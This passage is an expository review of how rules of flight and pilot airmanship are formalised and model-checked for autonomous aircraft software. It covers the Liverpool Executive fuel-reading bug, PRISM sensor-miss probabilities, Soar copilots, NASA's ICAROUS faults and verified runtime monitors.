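| Turn right | −0.50 | −3,040 | +22 |
| Fly straight on | −0.02 | −120 | −10 |
| Turn left | +0.33 | +2,000 | −10 |

When two formulas are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. If the planner measures distance in nautical miles, the right turn scores −0.5 and the other choices score −10, so the planner turns right and collides. If it measures distance in feet, the left turn is best at −10 and the right turn is worst at −3,040. The choice of unit alone determines whether the aircraft collides. Designers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale, which means deciding how many degrees of turn are worth a given loss of distance. That decision again ranks the rules, though less visibly than a numbered list does.

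In *Follow The Rules*, Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues used robustness scores to steer the search for an aircraft's next action. The search also favoured paths that their model of pilots' behaviour considered likely, based on 111 days of recorded flights at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport. The landing rule was:

◇(downwind ∧ ◇(base ∧ ◇□final))

This requires the aircraft to enter the three parts of the landing pattern in order. It must first fly parallel to the runway, then turn across the approach, and finally line up with the runway and stay aligned.

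The team tested the method in simulation on 100 randomly chosen pairs of starting points and destinations. For the better of the two imitation models, adding the robustness score raised the share of flights that reached their destination from 10% to 70%. The average rule score, where higher is better, rose from 0.4 to 0.8. However, an aircraft can satisfy most of a landing rule without landing. For landings from the east, the rule score was 0.8, although only 30% of the flights reached the runway.

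The experiment did not include head-on encounters, and the method would need changes to handle them. The search chose from 30 manoeuvres planned over 20 seconds, but the two aircraft in the example would collide in 18. Robustness was only one term in a sum, so a path that was likely or attractive enough could outweigh a breach. Aloor and colleagues claim no guarantee of compliance.

A planner could not use a model's confidence in classifying violations to choose the lesser of two, because confidence does not measure severity. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed an encounter in which one aircraft turned towards the runway in front of another that was already on final approach. It classified this as a hazard involving a right-of-way violation, with a confidence of 0.91 in that classification. A minor breach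 with clear evidence could receive a higher figure than a near-collision with poor evidence.

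## Airmanship: what pilots are expected to do beyond the rules

Airmanship is the conduct that people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. Webster and colleagues (2014) describe it as covering things that the Rules of the Air don't necessarily require, such as checking the aircraft's systems before take-off or diverting because of new information about the weather. In their account, it may also mean deliberately breaking a written rule when that is the safest course, for example to avoid a collision.

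Adding a duty that no rule mentions takes only another formula beside the existing ones, but allowing pilots to break a rule for safety means changing that rule's own formula. This is why the group had to replace the head-on formula in its left-turn experiment.

The CAA's *Airmanship*, a guidance page for pilots, puts more weight on obedience. It quotes Tony Kern's 1996 definition, in which a pilot consistently uses good judgment and well-developed skills to achieve the flight's aims, on a foundation of "uncompromising flight discipline". The page also lists five hazardous attitudes, beginning with "anti-authority", the belief that the regulations are for someone else. It does not mention breaking a rule for safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the law itself permits pilots to depart from the rules to avoid danger, so a pilot can do this and still be disciplined.

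The 2014 paper calls airmanship a "somewhat nebulous concept" that official documents such as the Rules of the Air do not define. ICAO did define it in a vocabulary published in 2007, according to the *airmanship* entry in the glossary of ANAC, the Brazilian regulator. But that definition relies on "good judgement", which a model checker cannot evaluate as true or false in a given state.

*You can take a pig and teach it to fly* (Flight Safety Australia, 2019) describes a pilot with about 200 hours' experience who was flying circuits at an aerodrome without a control tower when the wind changed to favour the opposite runway direction. The pilot announced the change by radio, and two others in the circuit replied with how they would leave and rejoin. A fourth pilot then took off in the old direction, towards the first, with a 10-knot tailwind. The first pilot's instructor called this an airmanship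 issue.

The writer could not remember any part of the training syllabus that specifically taught airmanship, and found that instructors emphasised different things. At one school, a student who started the engine with the aircraft's tail facing the hangar would instantly fail a test. At another, the examiner would cancel the flight if the windscreen was dirty. A list of airmanship requirements may therefore depend a good deal on whom the researcher asks.

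### Fifteen requirements from interviews

Webster and colleagues derived their airmanship requirements from interviews with subject-matter experts. They do not state how many people they interviewed, whether these were pilots, controllers or engineers, what they asked, or whether the experts disagreed. They also do not report showing the finished formulas to the experts. They call the requirements a representative sample, but this claim is hard to assess without knowing who the experts were.

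The paper announces fifteen requirements, but its main list has only fourteen airmanship formulas, and two of those express the same requirement. The fifteenth is probably a formula about old fuel readings that appears later in the paper, since the introduction describes it as part of the main list. Counted this way, the formulas fall into five kinds:

| Kind | Formulas | What they require of the Executive |
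|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | 7 | It keeps asking each of its seven subsystems for information |
| Checking fuel | 3 | It has a fuel reading when it starts the taxi, cruise and approach routes |
| Diverting | 2 | It responds to a notice of closed airspace with a new route |
| Pursuing the mission | 2 | It keeps the goal until the mission is complete, then drops it |
| Managing memory | 1 | It eventually deletes each fuel reading |

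Some of these requirements seem to come more from the program's design than from an interview. The seven attention formulas match the seven subsystems one for one, and a pilot would be unlikely to mention deleting an old fuel reading. The group probably combined what the experts said with what the program needed. That is a sensible way to write requirements, but it makes the interviews weaker evidence that the list captures what pilots mean by airmanship.

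In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues (2021) searched NASA's database of aviation safety reports for certain arrivals at Charlotte Douglas International Airport and found 29 reports containing 39 narratives. From these they took 99 statements about how pilots and controllers had kept a flight safe, and sorted them into 19 strategies for anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning.

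Arrivals at one airport are also a narrow sample, but readers can see where the strategies came from. The list includes strategies that the Liverpool one lacks, such as preparing an alternative plan before anything goes wrong and predicting when circumstances prevent the normal use of a procedure or regulation. This last strategy is close to the kind of airmanship that involves breaking a rule.

### Paying attention

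The first seven formulas are about polling, in which the Executive asks a subsystem for new information. The experts' requirement for fuel was that the commander "must pay attention to fuel levels during operation of the aircraft". It became:

□◇B polled(fuel)

This formula means that at every moment of the run, the Executive believes, either then or at some later time, that it has polled the fuel subsystem. The belief must therefore keep recurring forever, or "infinitely often" in temporal logic. Five of the other formulas differ only in the name of the subsystem.

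"Infinitely often" allows any delay between polls. An Executive that checked its fuel every ten hours would satisfy the formula but might run out between checks. The detect-and-avoid sensor must be polled much more often. With the group's 20,000-foot placeholder sensor, two aircraft approaching each other at 150 knots each would collide about 40 seconds after detection. An Executive that polled the sensor once a minute could hit another aircraft before reading that the sensor had detected it.

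The formulas also depend on the Executive deleting its beliefs about polling. If it polled the fuel subsystem once and kept the belief polled(fuel) for the rest of the run, the formula would hold even if it never polled again. Webster and colleagues point out that the program deletes these beliefs periodically. A second formula could verify this:

□◇¬B polled(fuel)

Together, the two formulas would require the belief to keep coming and going.

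The formula for the detect-and-avoid sensor has an extra condition, because the Executive polls this sensor only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases. In shortened form, it is:

□((¬B cruise ∧ ¬B emergencyAvoid) ∨ □◇B polled(das))

where ∨ means "or" and "das" is the sensor. As printed, this requires more than the paper intends. While the aircraft is cruising, the part before the "or" is false, so the part after it must be true. But that part requires the belief to recur for ever, including after landing, when the Executive no longer polls the sensor. The paper nevertheless lists the formula as verified. One possible explanation is that the Executive still had an old belief about polling the sensor when the flight ended.

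Asking for information is also only part of paying attention. An Executive could poll air traffic control every second, ignore every instruction, and still satisfy the formula for paying attention to controllers.

Limiting the delay between polls would be easier than limiting how the program uses the answers. In the poster *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues took requirements for a software pilot from training manuals and coded existing checklists into the program. Their properties require the program to start checking the items by a certain step, check every item, and finish within a certain range of steps. Limits like these rule out the ten-hour delay if we know how long a step takes.

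### Checking fuel and changing route

Three formulas require a fuel check before a new phase of flight. The one for taxiing is:

□(A send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, Num) ⇒ B fuel(taxi, level, M))

Whenever the Executive commands the planner to enact a taxi route, it must have a belief about the current fuel level. The formulas for cruise and approach differ only in the phase. Putting an action on the left of the arrow improves on the polling formulas because it ties the check to the moment when the fuel level matters.

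However, the formula does not require the Executive to have enough fuel. The Executive could set off believing that it had one litre left and still satisfy the formula. Pilots check the gauge to compare the fuel they have with the fuel they need, and Neogi and colleagues list this comparison among their strategies. In the Liverpool design, the Executive sends the fuel level to the planner and inspects the route it returns, so the comparison could happen there, but none of the published formulas tests it.

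Two formulas deal with notices from a flight information service, which broadcasts information that pilots need for a safe flight. In the paper's example, smoke affects the airspace within 5 nautical miles of a certain point, up to 10,000 feet. The requirement is to replan any route affected by such a notice, and the weaker formula is, in outline:

□(B closureNotice ⇒ ◇B enactRoute(divert))

Under the formula, any notice the Executive receives counts as affecting the route, so the environment subsystem must pass on only relevant notices. If it passed on a notice about smoke 300 miles away, the formula would require a pointless diversion.

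The weaker formula could also fail to detect a missed diversion. A printout of the Executive's memory at the end of one flight still lists its beliefs that it had put its taxi and cruise routes into effect. If a belief about a diversion also persists, it would satisfy the formula when a second notice arrived, even if the Executive did not act on that notice.

The stronger formula avoids this problem by requiring a sequence of events. After receiving a notice, the Executive must eventually request a route around that closure from the planner, then receive one, then instruct the planner to carry it out. An old belief cannot replace the new request. But the formula sets no time limit on any step, so an aircraft that diverted after flying through the smoke could still satisfy it.

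### Pursuing the mission and giving it up

The experts' requirement for the mission was that the commander "should endeavour to complete" it until it was complete. The formula uses one more temporal operator, R for "releases". The formula p R q means that q must remain true up to and including the moment when p becomes true, and for ever if p never does:

◇(B missionComplete R G completeMission)

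Once the Executive has the goal of completing its mission, it can permanently drop that goal only if it believes the mission is complete. The "eventually" at the start of the formula allows it to drop the goal temporarily and take it up again later.

Good pilots sometimes have to give up a goal, for instance when the destination closes and no useful alternative is within range. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is strict. They write that it might be better to let the Executive give up a goal it has decided is impossible, but they "do not permit this" here.

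The practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because the formula concerns a goal in the program's memory rather than the path of the aircraft. An Executive could turn back, land safely and stay on the ground for ever, as long as it kept the goal. But its plans depend on its goals, so an Executive that could not drop one might keep trying to resume the flight. A small change to the formula would give it a way out:

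◇((B missionComplete ∨ B missionImpossible) R G completeMission)

Someone would then have to specify when the Executive may acquire the belief missionImpossible. "Impossible" might be too strict a test, since pilots also abandon flights they could probably complete when the risk is too great.

The other mission formula requires the Executive to stop when it has finished:

□(B missionComplete ⇒ ◇□(¬G completeMission ∧ ¬I completeMission))

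After the mission, the Executive must eventually and permanently drop both the goal and the intention of completing it. The group remarks that this is almost too obvious to state for a human commander, but that it must be stated explicitly for a program. The formula assumes one mission per run, so an Executive that flew a second mission under the same goal would need a different formula.

### No formula for breaking a rule

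The published airmanship formulas all add duties to those in the Rules of the Air. None of them covers breaking a rule, although the paper names this as a possible part of airmanship. The 2011 left-turn formulas do not reappear in the 2014 list.

The taxi-clearance formula, one of the verified rules, has no exception for danger. An Executive beside a burning fuel truck would have to wait for permission to move, although a good human pilot might lawfully move away. Verifying a program with better airmanship would have required weakening the formula and then showing that the program moved without clearance only in real danger.

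### The leftover fuel reading

The formula about managing memory caught a real error in the Executive. It requires the program to eventually delete every fuel reading:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. An old reading is dangerous because the Executive passes a stored fuel level to the planner when it asks for a route. If it has two readings stored, it could use the wrong one and approve a route that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to fly.

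The group had tested the Executive in a flight simulator before beginning these checks. Most of the properties held, but some did not. In the failure that the paper describes in detail, AJPF stopped after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having explored 28 new states, and reported that the program violated the formula.

The report did not identify the cause, so the group reran the check in a slower mode that prints the agent's memory at every stage. In the state that caused the error, the Executive believed that it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh Airport, its destination. Although the flight was over, it still held the belief fuel(level,200,2), meaning 200 litres according to the second fuel message.

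The group first suspected the plans for approach and landing, because these contain the last fuel check of the flight, but those plans deleted their reading correctly. A search of the rest of the program showed that the Executive received a fuel reading at three points: before taxiing out, before the approach, and before taxiing to the ramp after landing. It deleted a reading at the last two points but not at the first. The paper doesn't explain why the second reading was left over rather than the first, but a later plan may have found two readings in memory and deleted the older one.

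The group fixed the error by adding one deed, -fuel(level,F,N), to a plan that the Executive carries out after the planner returns a route. AJPF then verified the formula in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, exploring 365 new states. This check took much longer than the first because it had to cover every run.

Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel, so an old fuel reading and a current one led to the same decisions. Webster and colleagues suggest that a simulation might have exposed the error if the aircraft had been minutes from the end of its mission without enough fuel to approach and land. A tester would have had to think of that flight. Model checking did not require anyone to choose the right flight, though someone still had to think of the formula to check.

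The fix may have affected another property. The Executive needed a fuel belief before the cruise, and the new deed may delete that belief, because none of the three readings comes between taxiing out and the cruise. The only check the paper reports after the fix is of the formula about deleting readings.

### Software copilots

Other researchers have used written procedures as their source for what a competent pilot does. In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues (2018) built a software copilot for the take-off of a large cargo aircraft. They wrote it in Soar, a framework that uses if–then rules and is meant to resemble human reasoning. The copilot had 15 rules, which covered the procedures for a normal take-off and an engine failure. It monitored the instruments and made the standard spoken calls, while a human pilot flew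 the aircraft and remained responsible for it.

The group automatically translated the rules into a model for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. One property required every run of a normal take-off to lead to the call "rotate", which tells the pilot to raise the nose. Another required the copilot to abandon the take-off if an engine failed below a threshold speed.

The checks on the normal take-off exposed an error in a counter that the copilot used while it waited for new data. The counter had no upper limit, so in a long enough wait it would exceed the range of its variable. As with the fuel reading, ordinary runs in Soar had not revealed the error, because something had always happened before the counter got that far.

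Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, designed a Soar copilot for short passenger flights over cities. They took its duties from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. For example, the copilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge a message, so that both know the pilot has received it. They tested two situations, one in which tall buildings make satellite positioning unreliable and one in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad.

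The team first modelled the pilot and copilot together and proved properties of the pair, on the assumption that each behaves as specified. They then translated the copilot into the language of another model checker, nuXmv, and ran 24 queries for the first situation and 26 for the second. The whole process revealed nine errors:

| Where the error was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the copilot | 5 | It did not reset the command to abort a landing after dealing with it |
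| Translation into nuXmv | 2 | Some variables had the wrong type |
| Copilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses affected the choice of a recommended sensor |
| Pilot's expected behaviour | 1 | The pilot selected a landing option one step too late |

The command that was never reset resembles the Liverpool fuel reading, since both programs kept outdated information. The type errors are more worrying for anyone who relies on a successful check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that one wrong declaration made every property that should have failed appear true.

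The copilot's judgement is easier to specify because its authority is limited. If it reports that a position sensor is unreliable and the pilot disagrees, it must keep using that sensor. The team proved that the copilot in its model always does this, including when the pilot is wrong. The model also assumes that the pilot responds to every warning, and the researchers left the case of a busy pilot who misses one for later work. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, a later account of the same two situations, also analyses what happens under fault conditions.

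Neogi and colleagues used some of their 19 strategies in a Soar agent that takes control of a drone that has lost contact with its pilot on the ground. They based the agent's contingency plan on documents such as a drone's flight manual and on interviews with drone pilots. Over a lightly populated area, two parts of the plan applied, one requiring a return to base after one minute and the other after eight. The agent learned to add timers of two and four minutes and to prioritize the shorter ones. According to the researchers, it had really learned to check the area below more often, and frequency is the aspect of attention that "infinitely often" leaves out.

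UPPAAL verified six requirements for this agent, including that it breaks ties between options with the best solution it has learned. That check took about 21 seconds on average. The researchers match the agent's behaviour to seven of their strategies, such as monitoring for signs that the plan needs to change. The seven do not include predicting when a regulation does not suit the circumstances.

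## Rules with distances in them, and sensors that miss

The UK's 2007 regulations forbade flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. This rule is easy to write as a temporal logic formula about distance, but the Liverpool group's usual environment model consisted of sensor messages, with no positions, speeds or headings. The model checker therefore had no distance to compare with 500 feet.

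The 500-foot alert in the 2014 list of requirements avoids this problem because the sensor measures the distance. But an aircraft that began to turn only after receiving the alert at 501 feet would break the rule even though it satisfied the formula.

Webster and colleagues had to change the model to check a rule about distance, as writing more formulas would not have helped. They report that a Liverpool master's student named Liu formalised sixty of the Rules of the Air in LTL in 2012, but concentrated on the translation rather than on verifying an aircraft's software.

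### Putting the aircraft into the model

Webster, Cameron and colleagues did this in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), and the 2014 paper describes the same experiment in more detail. They took an encounter that the Executive had already flown in a flight simulator and noted the aircraft's heading before the manoeuvre and after each of its two turns, as well as the time between the turns. They then wrote a small Java model of the airspace, with headings, speeds, latitudes and longitudes, so that the Executive could fly the same encounter inside the model checker.

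The unmanned aircraft is cruising towards a waypoint when an uncooperative intruder, one that never changes course, approaches head-on at a constant height. When the two are 20,000 feet apart, the sensor reports the intruder and the Executive enters the emergency-avoid phase. The aircraft turns 10.6 degrees to the right, as the head-on rule requires, and holds that heading until the intruder is out of the sensor's range. The Executive then returns to the cruise phase, and the aircraft turns left to resume its route.

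The property to check was:

□¬B separationUnsafe

One formula requires that the Executive never believe that separation is unsafe, where "unsafe" means that the intruder is less than 500 feet away. Unlike the alert formula, this one fails if the aircraft reacts but still gets too close.

The formula is still about a belief, so the result depends on when the program adds that belief. Webster and colleagues write that the program adds it "only in the event that" the distance is less than 500 feet. That rules out false alarms, but the proof depends on the converse, that the program adds the belief every time the distance falls below 500 feet. If a programming error meant it never did, the formula would hold even in a collision. The group probably built the model correctly, since they define the statement as true if and only if the distance is below 500 feet. A simple test would be to cut the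 sensor's range to 1,000 feet, which leaves too little room to turn, and confirm that the check fails. Neither paper reports such a test.

The 2012 paper presents the 500-foot rule as a minimum separation from all other aircraft, but the 2014 paper acknowledges that it is a rule about low flying. The regulations forbid flying so close to other aircraft as to create a danger of collision, but they do not give a distance. The group assumed that a safe distance would be at least 500 feet and applied that figure throughout the flight. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but the number in the verified property is the researchers' interpretation of "danger of collision". It is also small for head-on traffic, which can cover 500 feet in about a second.

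### One run, then a thousand

The first check covered a single run, because everything in the encounter was fixed, including the intruder, the path and the sensor range. Webster and colleagues recognise that this looks like ordinary testing, but argue that it offers more because AJPF evaluates a formally stated property at every step and prints the states leading to any violation. The advantage is small here, since a programmer could get nearly the same result by having a normal simulation stop whenever the distance fell below 500 feet.

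The group then varied the sensor's range. One line of Java made the model checker try every whole number of metres from 5,096 to 6,096 (roughly 16,700 to 20,000 feet), and the property held in all 1,001 runs. In an ordinary simulation, the same line would pick one range at random for each run.

The published distances suggest that most of these runs added little information. The aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart with a range of 20,000 feet and 944 feet apart with a range of 16,700 feet. Both separations are about 5.6% of the range, as expected if the aircraft turns instantly and both then fly in straight lines. Each metre of lost range therefore reduces the separation by about two inches, and the aircraft pass closest at the shortest range. If the pattern continues, they would pass within 500 feet only at ranges below about 8,900 feet, far outside the interval the group checked.

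Other changes to the encounter could matter more. The intruder in this model flies straight, but one that turned to its left would move towards the avoiding aircraft, as in the group's earlier example of a dangerous head-on encounter. The Executive was also reduced to the plans needed to detect and avoid traffic. Without its navigation plans, it could not reveal an error like the one the group planted in 2011, which came from a conflict between avoidance and navigation.

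### The model and the flight simulator disagree

The group compared the model with the flight simulator, which represents the aircraft's dynamics in much greater detail. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but 820 feet in the simulator.

Much of the difference arose because the aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second and so took about 13 seconds to turn 10.6 degrees. When the group added this turn rate to the model, the separation fell to 929 feet. They ran the model checker again, and the property still held for every range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet.

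This left a gap of 109 feet. The 2014 paper suggests that the roll rate may explain it, because an aircraft takes time to bank before it can turn and the model leaves this out. The group did not test the explanation, citing project constraints.

The remaining error is in the unsafe direction, because the model puts the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. At 20,000 feet this doesn't change the conclusion, since 820 feet is still well above 500. The papers do not give the simulator's result at 16,700 feet, but we can estimate it. Turning gradually has much the same effect as turning instantly a few seconds later, so it should reduce the separation by about the same amount at any range.

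| Version of the encounter | Separation with 20,000-foot range | Separation with 16,700-foot range | Range at which separation falls to 500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 944 feet | about 8,900 feet (estimate) |
| Model with a turn rate | 929 feet | about 745 feet (estimate) | about 12,400 feet (estimate) |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | about 635 feet (estimate) | about 14,300 feet (estimate) |

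On these estimates, the simulated aircraft would obey the rule throughout the interval the group checked, though with a margin of only about 135 feet at the short end. The gap between the revised model and the simulator could mislead a regulator at a range of 13,000 feet (last column), where the aircraft would pass about 530 feet apart in the model but about 425 feet apart in the simulator. AJPF would then verify the property for an aircraft that breaks the rule in the more detailed simulation.

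An engineer could allow for this by proving a larger separation than the rule requires. If the model never overstates the separation by more than 109 feet, proving that aircraft in the model stay at least 609 feet apart establishes 500 feet in the simulator. But the group measured this error in one encounter at one range, and it might be larger at a different speed or in a sharper turn. They also took the turn rate from the same simulated manoeuvre they used for the comparison, so the improved agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a new manoeuvre would have been. The simulator is also a model, so the margin would have to cover its errors too.

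### Detail against coverage

Webster and colleagues explain why a more detailed model may not give a more reliable proof. Suppose the Executive's sensor reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. In a message-only model, the model checker can try both answers at every point, which covers everything the sensor could report. A model with positions and speeds produces the alert only when a simulated aircraft approaches head-on. If none does, the model checker never examines how the Executive responds to the alert.

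The group therefore describes a trade-off between an abstract model, which covers every sequence of sensor messages but cannot express a distance, and a detailed one, which can express the distance but covers only the encounters built into it. The 500-foot experiment is an extreme case because it had a single head-on approach and varied only one quantity.

The same method could vary the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but the number of runs grows quickly. Combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 360 headings would take more than 36 million runs, and the model checker would still skip the values in between. Those gaps did not matter when a metre of range changed the result by two inches, but they could matter where a small change in heading determines whether the sensor detects the intruder.

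One way to cover the values in between is to reason directly about the equations of motion. Webster and colleagues describe a study in which Platzer and Clarke used a proof assistant to show that a roundabout manoeuvre for two aircraft is collision-free in all cases. Such a proof covers many more distances than 1,001 runs do. But it applies only to the manoeuvre, so someone would still have to show that the aircraft's software begins the manoeuvre when it should.

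The group suggests using several models with different amounts of detail. For the 500-foot rule, a message-only model could show that the Executive always responds to an alert, and a detailed one could show that the response leaves enough room. The two results can be combined only if the alert means the same thing in both models. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) combines levels of detail differently. It checks an abstract model of the decisions made by an unmanned aircraft that searches an arena and collects objects, but takes the numbers for each action from small simulations. This keeps the model small while giving its actions realistic consequences, although an error in a simulation would carry over into the check.

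### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

Shortening the sensor's range simulates late detection, but the sensor still detected the intruder in all 1,001 runs. The group had examined cases where the sensor misses the intruder entirely a year earlier, in the part of their 2011 technical report that uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

Webster and colleagues first gave the aircraft a perfect sensor and checked their three original rules. In PRISM's notation, the head-on formula was:

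P>=1 [ G (objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right) ]

G is PRISM's version of "always", and P>=1 requires the formula to hold with a probability of 1. All three rules passed.

They then made the sensor 95% accurate, meaning that it correctly identifies an aircraft approaching head-on 95% of the time. When an object approached during normal flight, the model moved to the emergency-avoid state with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise carried on as if nothing had happened. This time they asked PRISM for a number:

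P=? [ G (objectIsApproaching ⇒ state = EmergencyAvoid) ]

The answer was 0.867. A sensor that misses 5% of approaching aircraft led to a breach of the rule on about 13% of runs.

The result is below 95% because the formula covers the whole run, and a single miss makes it false. If misses are independent, the chance of detecting every aircraft is about 90% over two encounters and 86% over three. PRISM's figure of 0.867 lies between these, which would fit a model with two or three head-on encounters in a typical run. Few real flights have that many, so the figure reflects the amount of simulated traffic as well as the sensor's accuracy.

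The group describes the figure as the share of runs with an approaching object on which the aircraft turns right, but the formula also holds on any run in which no object appears. If the model contains such runs, the aircraft turns right on less than 87% of the runs with an approaching object.

A yes-or-no check would have failed for this sensor and for one that misses one aircraft in a million, since in both cases some run breaks the rule. PRISM can return the probability that a property holds along a path, as *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains, so it can distinguish the two sensors. A designer can use that probability to decide whether a better sensor is worth its cost. A regulator could set a required probability and use PRISM to test whether the aircraft reaches it.

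Webster and colleagues relate this to the certification limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Their figure is per run, so comparing it with the limit requires knowing how often aircraft meet head-on. For example, if this happened once in 1,000 flight hours and the sensor missed 5% of the oncoming aircraft, it would miss one every 20,000 hours, which is 50,000 times the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure. Most misses would not end in a collision, because the other pilot might turn or the paths might not quite meet, but to meet the limit, no more than one miss in 50,000 could end in one.

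A real sensor looks more than once, and how much the extra looks help depends on whether its misses are independent. If each look had an independent 5% chance of failure, two looks would miss only one aircraft in 400. But a sensor that fails to detect a small white glider against a cloud will probably fail again a second later, so extra looks help much less.

The study also left out false alarms, which the group considered less of a problem for the head-on rule, but they could matter for other rules. Near an aerodrome, a false alarm would make the Executive turn right where the rule is to turn left, with no traffic to justify it.

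The 0.867 also comes from a hand-written model, which may not match the Gwendolen program. Exporting the program from AJPF to PRISM, as Dennis, Fisher and Webster do in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, would remove that doubt, but the probabilities would still have to come from tests of the sensor.

### NASA's ICAROUS

A more recent check concerns ICAROUS, a software prototype that NASA uses in its research on unmanned aircraft. It combines separate modules for tasks such as avoiding traffic and staying out of closed areas. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz used SPIN to investigate a known fault in the decision-making module. After take-off, the part of the program that puts the flight plan into effect never started by itself, so the developers had added code to start it manually.

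The decision-making module contains a handler for each job, such as taking off, following the flight plan or landing. Each handler has a trigger, a condition that is either true or false. Only one handler runs at a time, and if several triggers are true, the handler with the highest priority runs. Landing has the highest priority, then following the flight plan, then taking off.

Humphrey and Muñoz wrote a model of this logic in PROMELA, keeping its names and structure close to the original code so people could compare the two. They repaired the model each time they found a fault, and each of the first two repairs led them to another.

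| What went wrong | Formula that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The flight-plan handler was waiting for the mission to enter its "flight" stage, but no part of the program ever set that stage | ◇(stage = flight) | The take-off handler sets the stage when it finishes |
| The flight-plan handler now started, but it set the same plan again and again | ◇(timesSet = 1) ∧ □(timesSet ≤ 1) | The handler sets the plan once and then stays active |
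| When landing interrupted the flight-plan handler, the program skipped the handler's closing steps | ◇(planEngaged ∧ ◇¬planEngaged) | The program runs the closing steps before it switches |

The fourth version of the model satisfied all the formulas. Simulation had already revealed the symptoms of each fault. SPIN's exhaustive search added the exact sequence of steps behind each failure and a check that the final version had none of the three faults. The search was fairly easy because only the number of time steps needed to reach each waypoint and to land varied. Even so, SPIN could not finish checking longer formulas about the order of all the waypoints.

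The researchers then put the repairs into an experimental version of the real software, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test involves the Traffic Monitor, a module that the model left out. It predicts when the aircraft will stop being well clear of other traffic, meaning far enough away under a numerical definition. The check found real faults in how ICAROUS moves from one stage of flight to the next, but provided no evidence that ICAROUS keeps its distance from other aircraft. The failed test is an example of the Liverpool trade-off, since a model without traffic cannot be used to check how a repair affects the response to traffic.

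ICAROUS handles distances in a separate component called DAIDALUS, which NASA Langley's *Formal Methods Research Program* describes as a library of formally verified detect-and-avoid algorithms. This separation is sensible because the geometry and the decision logic need different kinds of proof. The connection between them still has to be checked, and Humphrey and Muñoz plan to add the Traffic Monitor to their model.

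Correct mathematics can also be implemented incorrectly in the aircraft's computer. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Copilot, a NASA language for writing monitors that watch a system in operation. Copilot translates each monitor into C. The team's tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the C program matches the original monitor at every step, so that both raise the same alarms on the same inputs.

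During development, the tool exposed several faults in Copilot itself. In one, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for an input of zero in the original monitor but 1 in the C version. A monitor that used this function to check whether two aircraft were moving apart could report that they were when the distance between them was not changing. The developers have corrected the faults. A successful proof shows that the C program matches the monitor as written, so if an engineer typed 50 feet instead of 500, both would contain the mistake. Scott and colleagues treat such mistakes as a separate problem, for which Copilot users can use theorem provers.

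## Rules whose terms call for judgement

Many of the Rules of the Air have a word where an engineer needs a number. The engineer therefore can't check the number in a monitor by rereading the rule, as they could if they had typed 50 feet where the rule says 500. In 2011, Webster and colleagues called the rules "neither precise nor unambiguous" and warned that formalising their exact meaning could require very long formulas.

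### What the rules leave to the pilot

The terms that were hard to formalize require the pilot to judge how close is too close, how hard to try, how soon to act, or what someone else will do.

| What the pilot has to judge | Where it comes up in the rules | What the Liverpool group did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two aircraft are in danger | The head-on rule applies to aircraft meeting "head-on, or approximately so", with "danger of collision" | Used a signal from a sensor |
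| How close is too close | Aircraft must not fly so near each other as to create "a danger of collision" | Assumed that the planner avoids other aircraft |
| How hard to try | The commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision | Assumed that the Executive has only one measure |
| How hard to look for information | The weather rule covers forecasts that are "reasonably practicable" to obtain | Left the term out |
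| How soon to act | Aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing | Left the rule out and suggested richer logics |
| What others intend | Aircraft near an aerodrome must join or avoid the pattern formed by those intending to land | Left such rules out, then had a sensor report intentions in one experiment |

Where a signal or an assumption replaces the term, whoever designs the sensor or the planner makes the judgement. Leaving the term out can remove the duty altogether. For example, the weather rule, which can forbid a flight by an aircraft without radio contact, is based only on weather information that the commander could reasonably be expected to get. The word "reasonably" sets how much effort the commander must put into finding a forecast. One failed phone call may be enough at a remote airstrip but not at a large airport.

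The 2014 formula by Webster and colleagues refers to the Executive's belief that visibility or cloud at the destination is low, but not to how the Executive formed it. An Executive that never requested a forecast would never believe the weather was poor, so the formula would let it leave. The separate airmanship formula about polling the environment subsystem doesn't prevent this, because it sets no deadline and the first poll could come after take-off. A further formula could require a forecast before taxiing, but someone would still have to decide which forecasts count.

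Webster and colleagues use the rule about leaving the landing area as an example of one that may need a more expressive logic. They suggest two approaches. One uses the "next" operator to state that the Executive does not delay, which might look like this:

□((onLandingArea ∧ canLeave) ⇒ ○leaving)

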